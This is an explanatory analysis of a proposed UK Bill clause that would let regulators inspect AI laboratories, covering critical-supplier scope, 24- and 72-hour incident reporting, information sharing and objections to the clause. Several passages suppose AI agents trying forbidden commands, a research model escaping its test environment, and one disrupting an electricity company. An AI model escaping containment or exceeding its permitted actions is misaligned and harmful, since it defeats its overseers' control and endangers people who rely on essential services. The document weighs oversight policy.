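The government plans to set out much of the clause's detail in secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an Act, and to consult the industry. Until those regulations exist, a laboratory can't know exactly who would inspect it, what they could read or how much warning they would give.

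#### Which laboratories it could reach

The Bill mainly protects essential services, such as energy, health and drinking water, and some of the companies they rely on. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, or built something on an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

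An electricity company might use one of the example laboratory's released models to predict demand and adjust the supply. If the model failed, homes might lose power, so a regulator would have good reason to examine how the laboratory had tested it. The laboratory's research model, however, has no customers, so it isn't obviously supplied to anybody, even if it does much of the laboratory's work.

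Officials would have a stronger case for examining the research model after an incident. If it escaped and disrupted the electricity company, they would almost certainly need to know what it had been doing beforehand and who had been watching it to understand what had happened. They might then see the logs that show how far the research was automated. But if a clause gave them access only after an accident, they could not have used the logs to see that an accident was likely.

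The regulations could in theory also cover near misses, which Narayan gave as an example of what the government was considering. A near miss might be a case where a research model gets out of its test environment and staff stop it before it reaches the internet. A duty to report such cases would give officials regular evidence about what happens inside laboratories. Ministers would have to define a near miss carefully, because in a laboratory that runs thousands of agents, some may try forbidden commands and fail every day.

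They would also have to choose the inspectors. AISI has the expertise, but it now depends on laboratories' goodwill, which it might lose if its scientists were given legal powers. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has experience of inspecting companies but much less experience of testing AI models. A regulator could hold the powers and borrow AISI's experts when needed, though laboratories might not see much difference.

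#### Ordinary incident reports

The rest of the Bill would provide information about incidents without creating any special power over AI. Organisations within its scope would have to give initial notification of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive notifications alongside the relevant regulator. Some incidents would count even if they had not yet interrupted a service, so a hacker's access to a data centre could be reportable before it caused any disruption.

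Data centre operators, digital service providers and managed IT providers would also have to identify and tell the customers that an incident had probably harmed. This would help the example laboratory, which rents space in data centres and relies on the operators to tell it about intruders. The NCSC would hear about the intrusion too, and its staff at AITAC might be able to connect it with attacks on other AI companies.

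These reports would mostly describe attacks from outside. A data centre operator can report a break-in to the servers that hold the laboratory's weights, but it would not know that one of the laboratory's own agents had been misbehaving on those servers unless the agent also interfered with someone else's servers.

#### Safeguards, objections and replies

The promised consultation is one safeguard, since companies can point out unworkable rules before they take effect. Secondary legislation is a weaker safeguard because Parliament can usually reject regulations but not amend them, and it very rarely rejects any. MPs who liked a duty to report near misses but disliked a power to enter offices might have to accept both.

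Telecompaper reported that the government also proposed to restrict the international sharing of information under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. That should reassure a laboratory worried about its secrets reaching China, but it would still allow sharing with the United States, which belongs to the Five Eyes. A London manager might be comfortable with a British inspector reading a report on an unreleased model, but much less comfortable with American officials reading it before the parent company's board does.

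Smith's first objection is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. Her concern about time was reasonable, since the government had tabled the clause only a week earlier. MPs got another chance in November, when the Bill returned to the Commons, but debates on Lords amendments are usually short.

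Her second objection is that Britain depends on foreign models and might lose access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. British businesses need the newest models to compete and to defend themselves. As an example, Smith says that somebody had just used OpenAI's tools to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites.

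The figures show that companies sometimes hold models back from Britain, but they cover a period before the clause existed. The EU's higher figure is consistent with stricter rules causing delays, although companies may also have other reasons for launching later there. Even if the clause raised Britain's figure to the EU's, four more releases in every hundred would be delayed or withheld. How much this mattered would depend on which models were affected and how long the delays lasted.

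The clause would also be hard to enforce worldwide. Britain can fine a company that has an office in London or sells to British customers, and the company will probably pay. Britain has far less influence over a Chinese developer that releases an open-weight model for free. That developer may not know that a British energy company uses its model, and would lose no revenue by ignoring an inspector's letter. The clause may therefore burden companies that already have British staff and customers the most, including those that cooperate with AISI.

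The government's main reply is that it can't leave the companies to judge their own risks. Narayan made that argument when he first said ministers might strengthen the Bill, and he promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. This is a good argument for some power of inspection, but it doesn't by itself justify a particular clause. A narrower clause could require developers to cooperate after a serious incident without giving ministers such wide discretion the rest of the time.

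The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the Bill on 24 November 2026. Business Quarter reported that the Lords were due to examine the Commons' own amendments on 7 December, so the Bill was not yet law at the start of December.
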